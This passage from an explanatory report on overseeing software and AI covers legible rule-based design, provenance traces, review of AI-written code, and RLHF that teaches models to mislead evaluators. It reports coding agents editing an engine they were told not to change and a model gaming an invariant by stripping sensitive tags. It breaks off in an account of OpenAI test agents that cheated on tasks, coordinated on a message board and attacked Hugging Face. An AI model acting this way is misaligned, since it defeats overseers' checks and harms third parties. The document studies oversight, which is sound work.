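The rule deletes a post's comments however the post is deleted. In a conventional program, the code that deletes a post would also delete its comments. If moderators delete posts through a different routine, a programmer has to remember to repeat the instructions there. The first pump's missing door check was this kind of omission.

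Only the rules connect the concepts. Even a request from a user's browser counts as an action of a special concept called Web, the only concept that can start a chain of actions.

### One registration, step by step

Suppose Ana registers on a website with a username, an email address and a password. Two of the rules that handle her request are, in simplified form:

```
Registration
when   a request to register arrives, with a username and an email address
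then   create a user with that username and address

NewPassword
when   a request to register arrives, with a password
       and the User concept creates a user
then   set that user's password
```

Other rules give each new user a blank profile and a token that keeps her logged in. If User cannot create the account, a rule called RegistrationError sends back an error message. Once the other actions have succeeded, RegistrationResponse sends the reply.

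A program called the synchronization engine applies the rules and records every action.

| | Action | Result | Rule responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web: request | Ana's details arrive | none, as it came from outside |
| 2 | User: register | a new user | Registration |
| 3 | Password: set | a stored password | NewPassword |
| 4 | Profile: register | a blank profile | the rule for new profiles |
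| 5 | JWT: generate | a login pass | the rule for login passes |
| 6 | Web: respond | Ana sees that she has registered | RegistrationResponse |

All six records have the same *flow token*, an identifier for everything that follows from Ana's request. When a rule fires, the engine copies the token from the actions that triggered it to the new actions. A rule that needs several actions fires only if they all have the same token. Without tokens, if Ben were registering at the same moment, NewPassword might combine Ana's request with the creation of Ben's account and set his password to hers.

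The engine also links each action to the actions that triggered it, and labels the link with the name of the rule. Action 3 has links to actions 1 and 2, both labelled NewPassword. This record of where each action came from is its *provenance*. The links also prevent repetition, because the engine checks whether an action already has a link with a rule's name before applying that rule to it. If the computer crashes halfway through, the engine can go through all the records again without creating Ana's account twice.

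The pattern loses the close match between program text and execution that Dijkstra and other advocates of structured programming wanted. The six rules for a registration can appear in any order and in any number of files, so the reader has to find them all and work out the sequence, or get it from the trace. Meng and Jackson admit that splitting behaviour into such small rules makes it harder to understand a whole series of actions at a glance. They think this is partly offset because one rule can often replace code that a conventional program would repeat in several places.

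### From an unwanted action back to its rule

The registration rules contained a fault. If Ana chose an unacceptable password, the site rejected it. When she tried again with a better one, the site showed an error saying that the username already existed.

A reviewer could work backwards from her complaint:

1. She looks up Ana's second request and reads the other actions with the same flow token. User refused to create the account because the name was taken, which is what it should do.
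2. She searches for the action that created the existing user. It belongs to Ana's first request, and its link is labelled Registration.
3. In the records of the first request, she sees that Password rejected the password after User had created the account.
4. She reads Registration and finds that it creates a user without waiting to learn whether the password is acceptable.

Meng and Jackson looked up an affected client's request, collected the rules responsible for the actions in its flow, and gave them to a language model with a description of the problem. The model correctly identified the cause and suggested checking the password first. The repair added two rules and changed one, and the rest of the registration worked as before.

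This is a good example of how provenance can help someone identify what to stop or repair. If Knight Capital had recorded such links, staff could have traced any one of its unwanted orders to Power Peg. But this is one account of a small program, written by the people who designed it. They do not report how long the search took or compare it with a search through conventional code.

The pattern itself also contributes to the fault. In an earlier version, which Jackson proposed in a 2021 book, a chain of actions succeeded or failed as a whole, so a rejected password would have undone the creation of the user. Meng and Jackson dropped this behavior, partly because an action such as sending a notification would have to wait until the whole chain had succeeded. Programmers now have to write rules to handle chains that fail halfway, and they can forget one.

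An operator might also use the rules to halt part of a system. If a rule is sending thousands of unwanted emails, she could in principle switch it off and leave the rest running. Meng and Jackson describe adding, removing and replacing rules as a way to develop an application, but they did not test switching off a rule in an emergency. Doing so would carry some of the risks that Knight's staff faced when they removed the new code, because another part of the program may depend on the rule.

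### The blogging application

Meng and Jackson tried out the pattern on RealWorld, a benchmark in which programmers build the same blogging site with different tools. More than 100 versions of the site exist. Its users write articles, comment on them, mark favourites and follow each other.

Meng and Jackson first wrote the server side of the site by hand, and it passed the benchmark's automated tests. This shows that the pattern can handle a small but realistic application.

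They then had a language model generate a second version. For each concept, the model wrote a specification from a short prompt, then code from the specification, without seeing any other concept. Almost all of these steps worked on the first attempt. The rules took several rounds because tests kept revealing missing ones.

Jackson (2026), in *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, a set of slides, attributes the difference to familiarity. Many applications need passwords and comments, so a model has seen many examples of them, but the rules are specific to one application. This explanation is plausible, and it is a problem for an overseer because decisions about who may do what usually concern more than one concept and so belong in the rules, which were harder for the model.

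Meng and Jackson also examined three conventional versions of the site. Programmers usually divide such sites into layers for incoming requests, logic and stored data, and then divide each layer by subject, such as articles or users. This is supposed to limit how much code a reviewer has to read. But in all three versions, the logic for articles accessed the stored data for users. In one version, the logic bypassed the data layer to access the database, and the code that received requests about articles called the logic for comments.

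Jackson's slides compare two versions of a feature that lets users mark articles as favourites. In one version, a user's record lists her favourite articles, an article's record holds the number of people who like it, and the logic for articles updates both. Someone who wants to know how favourites work has to read all three. In Meng and Jackson's version, a Favorite concept contains the feature.

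These examples show what can go wrong with conventional layers, but not how often it does. They come from only three of the hundred or more versions, and Meng and Jackson do not say how they chose those three. They say they have not yet made a systematic comparison. Also, code that breaks a design rule is not necessarily faulty, as the studies of MISRA C showed.

### The check that nobody wrote

The generated version also had a security fault. Its rules did not ensure that the person deleting a comment had written it. The benchmark's tests did not check this, so a version could pass all of them while letting people delete each other's comments. Meng and Jackson found the fault with their own ad hoc tests.

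They do not print the faulty rule, but it might have looked like this:

```
when   a request to delete a comment arrives
       and the login check succeeds
then   delete that comment
```

The repaired rule would need one more line:

```
where  the person who logged in wrote that comment
```

The faulty rule is short and clear, and every line in it belongs there, so a reviewer will notice the problem only if she thinks about who should not be able to delete a comment. If Ben deletes Ana's comment, the trace doesn't help much either, because it shows a request, a successful login check and a deletion, all linked to a rule that worked as written. Legible rules make it easy to see what a program does, but they don't show where a rule or condition is missing.

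The pattern does help a reviewer who has thought of the question. Since only rules can trigger a concept's actions, she can list every rule that deletes a comment and check whether each one depends on the author. In a conventional program, she would have to find all the code that can change the stored comments, and judging by the three RealWorld versions, some of it may be in unexpected places.

A checklist could prompt a reviewer to look for missing rules. Jackson and Meng's lecture lists common uses of rules, such as allowing only the author to delete a post. A reviewer who went through the list for each kind of content would probably have noticed that comments had no such protection. The list wouldn't help with dangers specific to one application, such as the air bubble in the hospital pump.

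### Using a tool to look for missing rules

Rules with a fixed form are also easier for software to check. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (Cunha, 2026) gives them a precise mathematical meaning and introduces a tool called FOUNDRY. A person states an *invariant*, a condition that should always hold once the rules have finished reacting, and FOUNDRY searches for a sequence of actions that breaks it.

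One of Cunha's examples combines two concepts. Label attaches tags to messages. A dead-letter queue keeps messages that a system failed to process, which he calls dead messages, so that someone can retry them later. Dead messages often end up in less protected storage, so the invariant is that no dead message has the tag "sensitive". Two rules maintain it:

```
when   someone tags a message as sensitive
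where  the message is dead
then   retry the message

when   processing of a message fails
where  the message has the tag "sensitive"
then   raise an error
```

Retrying a message takes it out of the dead-letter queue, and the error is supposed to block the failure before it takes effect. When Cunha removed the first rule, the tool found that submitting a message, letting it fail, and then tagging it as sensitive broke the invariant. So a tool can find a missing rule if somebody has stated what the rule should achieve. An operator could use the same check to see what might happen if she switched off a rule.

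Cunha's own mistakes are some of the best evidence that short rules can be hard to get right. He wrote rules by hand for twelve designs across three small applications, and the tool showed that only three were correct at the first attempt. Those three needed two or three rules each, while the other nine needed between four and eleven. Simple rules can have a complicated combined effect. A novice seems unlikely to do better, but one expert's account of his own errors is weak evidence about programmers in general.

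The language model GPT-5.5 did fairly well when Cunha gave it only the concepts and the invariants. In seven of nine runs its first set of rules satisfied the invariant, and in the other two it succeeded after seeing the sequence that broke its first attempt. But in two of the three runs on the dead-letter queue, the rules satisfied the invariant by removing the "sensitive" tag from dead messages, which left confidential messages where they were. The rules in the third run were no better, because they forbade anyone to tag a dead message as sensitive.

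To exclude such solutions, Cunha had users supply *scenarios*, sequences of actions that the application must allow or forbid. Catching the missing check on comments would probably require a scenario, because the stored data look the same after a deletion no matter who requested it. Someone would have to forbid the sequence in which Ana writes a comment and Ben deletes it. When Cunha had the model propose scenarios for a person to classify, 26 of the 72 runs that followed failed to produce the intended design because an important scenario was missing. So a reviewer who uses the tool can still overlook something, although she has to think about behaviour instead of reading rules.

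The tool also checks only small cases, with at most three things of each type and ten steps. Within those limits, each check took less than a minute. For one design, allowing four things instead of three increased the time from 35 seconds to more than 12 minutes. Cunha co-authored the MIT team's later work and designed the test cases himself, so this is not an independent evaluation.

### Microservices and event logs

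Many companies already divide large applications into *microservices*, small programs that run separately. Microservices resemble concepts, but they can send each other requests and read each other's data. Jackson's slides cite the bank Monzo, which had more than 1,500 services with 9,300 dependencies between them, or about six per service. Someone who changes one service may have to check several others.

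Concepts don't depend on each other, so the rules have to connect them. The rule RegistrationResponse, for example, waits for five actions and uses data from three concepts. In the MIT EECS press release *MIT researchers propose a new model for legible, modular software*, Jackson accepts that programmers still have to deal with the complexity of interacting features, but says that "now it's out in the open". That is a real gain for a site with a dozen concepts, but nobody has shown that people could follow thousands of rules that trigger one another.

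Logs like the MIT engine's are not new either. In *event sourcing*, a program stores every event in order and can rebuild its current data from the list. *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a larger team, claims that the engine's log is easier to read because it records actions that users would recognise. It says that ordinary event records become harder to read over time, as programmers add details for the other programs that process them. This sounds likely, but the paper offers no measurements.

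The provenance links are a clearer advantage. In the MIT design, the engine that triggers an action also records the rule behind it, so a programmer can't forget to record it. Programmers can instead add a log to existing code. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) proposes this for AI agents, using a component that makes an entry before and after each action and whenever one fails. Such a component can be added to almost any program, but the programmer has to make it record why each action happened.

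Neither kind of log shows what happens inside an action. If Password compares passwords incorrectly, the trace will show only that the check succeeded, and a reviewer has to read the concept's code to find the error. The trace also depends on the engine, so someone who changes the engine can run actions without recording them.

### Students and their coding agents

In autumn 2025, students in a software design course at MIT used the pattern and language models to build about 80 individual and 20 team projects. According to Jackson's slides, the class had 75 students, mostly in their third or fourth year, who spent two weeks learning to design concepts.

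The students' projects kept concepts in one folder, rules in another and the engine in a third, which they were not supposed to change. Many students were tempted to let commercial coding agents work on the whole project, and these agents sometimes changed the engine as a shortcut to adding some behaviour. Meng and colleagues found this alarming but easy to detect, because any change outside the first two folders was suspect. They found no legitimate reason for any of the engine changes, and say that a concept could have provided the same behaviour more simply.

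This is encouraging evidence that a reviewer could spot an improper change from its location, before understanding what it did. Spotting changes to the engine is especially important because the trace relies on the engine. But the paper does not report how many such changes there were, how long they went unnoticed, or whether reviewers missed any. The method also cannot catch a harmful change in a folder where changes are normal. For example, the missing check on comments was a fault in the rules, which are expected to change.

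The structure did not ensure that students understood their programs. Students who relied heavily on coding agents lost some of their grasp of their own projects, even though those projects used the same pattern as everyone else's. The course also taught an alternative, in which a model generates one concept at a time from a specification, and this may have kept students more involved. In the team's experiments, a concept cost less than $0.09 to generate this way and more than $3 with a commercial agent.

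### Codes of conduct for research agents

Meng and colleagues also applied the pattern to AI agents that do research on their own. Such an agent normally leaves a list of the tools it used, mixed with its commentary. A reader can see that the agent edited a file, but not whether it had a reason beforehand or made one up afterwards.

Their remedy is a *code of conduct*, a short document that names the agent's activities as concepts and states the rules between them. Hypothesizing covers the agent's ideas and the predictions that follow from them, Editing covers changes to the code, Experimenting covers tests, and Evaluating covers measurements. One rule reads roughly like this:

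```
when   the agent tries out a change in its working copy
where  a hypothesis that it has already formed supports the change
then   commit the change
```

*Committing* a change saves it permanently in the project. The agent can try anything in its working copy, but it can commit only changes that are based on a hypothesis. Other rules can require the agent to run an experiment and compare the result with the prediction.

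This rule could block a commit as well as produce a record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which assesses how much oversight published agent systems allow, distinguishes a trace from a checkpoint, which must come before a consequential action. A rule that blocks a commit is a checkpoint, similar to an interlock, if the agent has no other way to save its changes. But the rule can only enforce the order of events, so an agent could satisfy it by writing down a worthless hypothesis just before each commit.

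The researchers tried codes of conduct in three projects.

| Task | What the trace revealed |
|---|---|
| One agent trained a small language model and kept the changes that improved it | it kept returning to the same settings, apparently without registering that it had already tried them |
| One agent made a numerical simulation run faster | one change worked, but the agent's explanation could not account for the improvement |
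| Several agents, with another supervising them, adjusted a simulated semiconductor device | how the agents' separate lines of work fitted together |

The second result is the most useful to an overseer. The code of conduct kept the explanation separate from the measurement, so a reader could see that they did not match. An ordinary record would have shown only a faster program and a convincing explanation, and someone who trusted that explanation might have applied the same idea elsewhere without success.

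All three projects made progress on their tasks, and the researchers did not find that the codes of conduct made the results worse. But they describe no matching runs without a code, so it's hard to know what the agents would have achieved without one. They call their conclusions modest, and had submitted to another venue a fuller account of the experiments and of how to enforce the codes. None of the findings concerns a dangerous action. The traces revealed wasted effort and a wrong explanation, and the researchers do not report that anyone used a trace to stop an agent.

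Other researchers have reached similar ideas. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) sets five requirements for agents that run experiments. One requires a record of every attempt, including invalid proposals and crashes, with links to the change, the run, the measurement and the decision. Another requires that fixed rules, not the agent, decide whether to accept a result. Such links are harder to keep intact when several agents and outside services work together, and *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) lists how to do so as an open research question. This agreement suggests that the MIT team is addressing a real need, but it is not a test of their solution.

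### How to test whether the trace helps

No independent test of the pattern seems to exist yet. In MIT's press release, Kevin Sullivan and Thomas Ball, two computer scientists who were not involved in the research, praise the idea, but neither reports having tried it. Meng and Jackson thank Sullivan for discussions and build on his earlier work, so he is not a complete outsider. The MIT team's studies do not measure what share of faults people find, how quickly they find them, or whether they can halt a misbehaving program in time.

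*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a test that would fill part of this gap. An operator who did not follow an incident receives only the trace and has to say, for each of the agent's actions, why the agent started it, which options it rejected, and which policy authorised it. The MIT links should make the policy easy to find, because each action leads directly to a rule. They would also help explain why the agent started an action, at least as far back as the original request. The operator would often be unable to identify the rejected options, because a trace of actions does not include options that the agent considered but never tried.

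In a stronger test, experimenters could put the same faults, including some missing checks, into a conventional version of the RealWorld site and one built from concepts. They would record how many faults reviewers found and how long operators took to halt the unwanted behaviour without shutting down the whole site. More than 100 conventional versions are available, so the experimenters could avoid comparing the pattern with an unusually bad program. Sheil objected that the early experiments on structured programming had made that kind of comparison.

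## People reviewing code written by language models

Coding agents like the ones MIT's students used are now everyday tools in software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. The amount of code the models write is harder to measure, because nothing in a program's text reliably shows who wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traces of AI in 17% of the latest pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects. (A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program that its author asks colleagues to accept, or *merge*.) The true share is probably higher, since some AI use leaves no trace. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied carried a label attributing them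 to AI.

When a colleague writes a change by hand, she has to work out what each line should do before a reviewer sees it. If a language model wrote the change, she may have only skimmed it, so the reviewer may be the only person who tries to understand the code before it runs.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits. It gave He and colleagues its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

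The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

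Across the company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment in the review | 39% | 21% |
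| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end. Roughly 11 of the original 100 had no human reviewer, compared with 99 of the 310. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, but this was a much smaller share of the total. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, but reviewers with twice the work probably didn't read everything as carefully as before.

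Evidence from other organisations is more mixed. In the 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so their code already got less review than most.

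*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got these requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for code that people wrote without AI, which makes more sense because newcomers are more likely to break something.

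Reviewers seem to put effort into reviewing AI's code when they engage with it. In a study by He and colleagues, pull requests with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports more comments for four of the five agents it covers, but slightly faster merging. Merging may have been faster because people gave those agents smaller and better-defined tasks.

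### What a flat revert rate leaves out

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which remove an earlier merged change, fell slightly as AI use grew. One might expect that share to rise if reviewers were letting more faults through. Authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

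It is much weaker evidence that the number of faults stayed the same. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. A group of developers that used to merge 1,000 changes and revert 20 of them (2%) would now merge 1,800 and revert 28 (about 1.6%). The revert rate would fall, but eight more changes would be bad enough to undo.

A revert also requires somebody to notice a failure and identify the change that caused it. Knight Capital broke Power Peg in 2005 and found out in 2012, so for seven years that change would have counted as a success. Repairing a fault with a further change, instead of undoing the original, doesn't count as a revert. He and colleagues found that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests as a whole. They could not tell whether these fixed old faults or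 new ones, because they lacked the company's records of reported problems.

The merge rate, which fell gradually from 91% to 85%, is even less informative. A merge means less when a reviewer approves the change without comment or when an AI tool approves it automatically, which the company began to allow late in the period.

The company could measure what its reviewers miss by seeding faults into a small sample of changes and removing any that they let through.

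### Similar readability, different problems

Reviewers can expect code written by language models to be about as readable, on average, as code written by people. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, gave 2,735 Python tasks to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, and compared the readability of the results with that of code people had written before 2022. The models' code scored higher in 57% of comparisons on functions from real projects and in 51% on programming puzzles. The score is a statistical model of people's ratings and has the weaknesses of earlier readability scores, so these small differences don't mean much.

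Two of the researchers also read 1,000 pairs of programs, each matching a human's code with the most readable of the five models' answers to the same task. The human's code, when it was worse, usually had missing comments and inconsistent style. The model's code was most often worse because it was needlessly complicated or had comments that repeated the code. Models' code also called routines from outside libraries without explanation and used several variables for the same job.

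In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) seem to find the opposite, that models write simpler code. They gave three models the descriptions of 787,562 functions from open-source projects and compared the models' versions with the originals.

| Language | Average lines, people | Average lines, models | Cyclomatic complexity, people | Cyclomatic complexity, models |
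|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Java | 14.1 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| C | 26.4 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

The models' code was also more uniform than people's. The next symbol was easier to predict, even after the researchers replaced all the names with placeholders.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ye and colleagues looked for complexity only where a model had written the less readable version, whereas Improta and colleagues averaged over all their samples. Improta and colleagues also used older models, such as GPT-3.5 for Python and Java. When they tested Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) on 600 difficult tasks, its functions were almost as long as people's in Python and Java, and about four-fifths as long in C. A reviewer who learnt in 2024 to expect short, formulaic code from a model would need to revise that expectation.

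Short code is not necessarily good code. Improta and colleagues think the older models' functions were short partly because they left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. The comparison slightly favours the original programmers, who knew the rest of the project, while the models were given only a description. But a model used in real work without that information will leave out the same things.

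The number of problems in the models' code depends on the language and the model. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, an earlier version of the study, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) report that automatic checkers flagged, on average, about 4,000 fewer of the models' Python functions than of people's, but about 22,000 more of the models' Java functions. In C, people's code had more of the most serious security warnings, mainly about writing past the end of a block of memory. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) found fewer bugs overall in GPT-4o's Python than in people's, though on the hardest problems GPT-4o's code sometimes had structural defects that people's did not.

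On the 600 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's code had about as many general warnings as people's code, 933 compared with 947. Its code did worse on security, with at least one security warning on 30% of tasks, compared with 23% for people. The tasks came from a set on which older models had done badly, so these rates don't describe the model's ordinary work. All of these studies also count warnings from automatic checkers, and nearly half of the warnings about Python code written by people came from a single rule that programmers often break on purpose.

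### A tidy function with a missing check

Here is a hypothetical function that a model might write for the hospital pump:

```
def start_pump(dose, rate, door_open):
    # Start treatment safely
    set_dose(dose)
    set_rate(rate)
    run_motor()
```

The function is short and well named, and because it contains no decisions, its cyclomatic complexity is 1, the lowest possible score. It is also dangerous, because it receives the state of the door but never uses it. Adding the missing check would raise the score, as it would for the first pump's alarm routine.

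Warnings about unused values like *door_open* were among the most common for the older models' code. In Python, checkers found about 27,000 unused values in functions written by people and 213,000 in functions written by one model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Improta and colleagues suggest that models copy the inputs from the request without working them into the code. A checker can flag an unused value, but it can't determine whether the value is unnecessary or a safety check is missing. Deleting *door_open* from the first line would remove the warning without making the pump safer.

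Such omissions can raise code's score on common measures of quality. The Maintainability Index, which many development tools display, falls as code gets longer and more complex. The models' functions scored 7 to 10 points higher than people's in all three languages, and Improta and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' functions being shorter.

Structural measures are also poor guides to where the warnings are. In Java written by people, the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and the number of warnings was 0.13 after Improta and colleagues allowed for code length, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Before that adjustment it was 0.49, but longer code gives a checker more to flag. For security warnings, no measure had a correlation stronger than 0.21 in any language, whoever wrote the code. A reviewer who reads only the complicated functions will therefore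 miss many of the problems.

Readability may be no better as a guide to whether a program works. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in readability scores between programs that passed their tests and programs that failed. Only about 5% of the programs failed, so they could have missed a small difference. Still, these results give reviewers little reason to trust a program because it reads well.

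In code written by people, neat names and layout may once have been a more useful sign that the code was correct, because a programmer who took care over them had perhaps also taken care over the logic. A language model produces neat names and layout even when it has misinterpreted the request.

The faults that survive are often ones that a reviewer can't find by reading the code alone. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 126 studies and describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers. Respondents found syntax errors easy to spot and fix, but had more trouble with misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten special cases. To find these, a reviewer has to compare the code with what the requester wanted.

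### Training for approval and training for checkability

The way developers train a model can affect how easily people find its mistakes. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they approve of. This works well if people approve of correct answers, but it also rewards wrong answers that people mistake for correct ones.

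*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts. The training was not intended to make the model mislead people. Evaluators had a few minutes to judge each answer, which came from the model either before or after training, and the researchers checked their judgements against known solutions. Approval rose more than correctness did. On programming problems that both versions got wrong, the share of programs that evaluators accepted rose by about 18 percentage points.

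Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to train in the opposite direction, using school mathematics problems. They first confirmed that training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to check. They then repeated a cycle with two kinds of model:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to judge whether a solution is correct.
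2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions. In its "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong ones that do.
3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it.

As training went on, people working under a time limit became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, even though only the small model had taken part in the training. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky ones. Developers can therefore train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, but the same method also produces a model that is better at hiding mistakes.

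Both experiments used models much weaker than those that write code today. They show that training can make a model's output more or less legible, but not which effect it has had on current models. School mathematics is also an easy case, because each problem has one right answer and a short solution. Nobody can score a change to a hospital pump's software so simply. A verifier without the door rule would reward the tidy function above.

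### Losing practice at debugging

A reviewer can find subtle faults only if she is good at debugging, which people have traditionally learnt by writing programs and fixing their own mistakes. A programmer who has a machine write her code loses the practice she needs to check it, just as Bainbridge worried that plant operators would lose their skills when their work was automated.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin), published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes an experiment with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. They knew Python but not Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. All of them used Trio to complete short programming tasks, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. The group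 with the assistant finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One likely reason is that people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. Among those who used the assistant, people who asked it to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than people who had it write everything. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning.

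The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can hinder learning something new. It is weaker evidence that experienced programmers lose skills they already have, because it was short and the quiz came straight afterwards. He and colleagues cite work suggesting that the ability to check AI output is concentrated among experienced developers. If so, companies can rely on those developers for now, but will need replacements who have learnt to debug in some other way.

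The effect on the code itself may be less serious. He and his colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which researchers found no sign that code developers had written with AI was harder for other developers to maintain.

### Code arranged for an AI reader

As models write more of a program, they also read more of it, and programmers have begun to organize projects for them. Ye and colleagues describe "cursor rules", standing instructions that shape what the AI code editor Cursor writes. These rules resemble the comments Boden wanted, but they are written mainly for models rather than people.

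Asking for readable code in such instructions helps only a little. Ye and colleagues wrote 16 versions of the request for each of 328 small problems. Describing the desired style or listing things to avoid made the code significantly more readable when added to an otherwise bare request. When the request already had everything else, only adding the *function signature*, the line that names a function and its inputs, made a significant difference. All these features together explained less than 30% of the variation in readability.

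Some of the same qualities make code easier for both people and models to work with. Ye and colleagues cite research in which models, like people, struggled to interpret code that was hard to read. But code arranged to suit models can be harder for people to read. Providers charge by the amount of text a model processes, so the indentation and blank lines that help a person add to the bill. A model can also search a thousand files in seconds, so a team whose models do all the searching has less reason to keep related code together. The project could then become hard for people to follow, and the team might not notice until someone has to find a mistake the model made.

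### Leaving the review to other models

Models can review code too. They don't get tired, and they can read every change, which the company's human reviewers had stopped doing. They should be good at recognising familiar mistakes, such as passwords written into the code or results that a program never checks. Some of this doesn't require AI, since the checkers Improta and colleagues used find such patterns with fixed rules.

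The company's experience gives this reply some support, since AI tools took over much of the reviewing without a sharp rise in reverts. But the records show how often the tools reviewed a change, not how many faults they caught, and He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such reviewers.

The main danger is that the model reviewing the code may overlook the same faults as the model that wrote it. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of faults and a person misses 50%. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of faults get past both. If the person misses everything the AI misses, 20% get past both, and her review adds nothing. The same reasoning applies to a second AI reviewer, whose misses are more likely than a person's to match the first one's.

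Some indirect evidence suggests that models share weaknesses. Improta and colleagues found that code from different models was statistically more similar to other models' code than to people's. They chose their difficult tasks partly because at least two older models had made the same type of mistake on them. Code from Claude Opus 4.8, which was not used to choose the tasks, drew a warning of that same type on 63% of the 600 tasks. Some of these tasks are probably difficult for anyone, since people's code drew general warnings on a similar share. A model may still recognise a mistake in review that it would make when writing.

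A reviewer that sees only the code and the request can't find some faults. If the request didn't say that only a comment's author may delete it, a model reviewing the code has little more reason to add that check than the model that wrote it. It might guess the rule for comments, which are common, but it is much less likely to guess what a particular hospital wants the program to do after an air bubble. Someone who knows the hospital has to decide that and make sure the program does it.

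People have limited attention, so they also have to decide which changes to review. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The sensible way to choose is by how much harm a mistake could do. A person should read a change that could start the pump's motor, but a model can probably check a change to the colour of a button.

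A company can divide the work like this only if it can tell what a change might affect. With the second pump, a person reviews any change to the table of states. With the first, the routine for clearing an alarm can start the motor, so a change that seems to affect only alarms may be the change that most needs human review.

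## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had left messages on systems that OpenAI controlled, describing what they were doing and often why. But OpenAI did not realise that its agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known security flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 2026 that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Some of these were probably impossible, and agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. The unsolved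 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board improvised by the agents on a shared server. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

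### What people knew at each stage

OpenAI had the messages and a transcript of each agent's run. A transcript records the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Hugging Face had only the logs of its own systems.

| Date | Event | Record | Who could read it, and who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | agents in training use a message board and reach the internet | messages and transcripts | OpenAI could; an internal team saw some of this activity around that time |
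| 27 June | a security tool reports unusual network activity | the alert, messages and transcripts | OpenAI could; on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and a message board |
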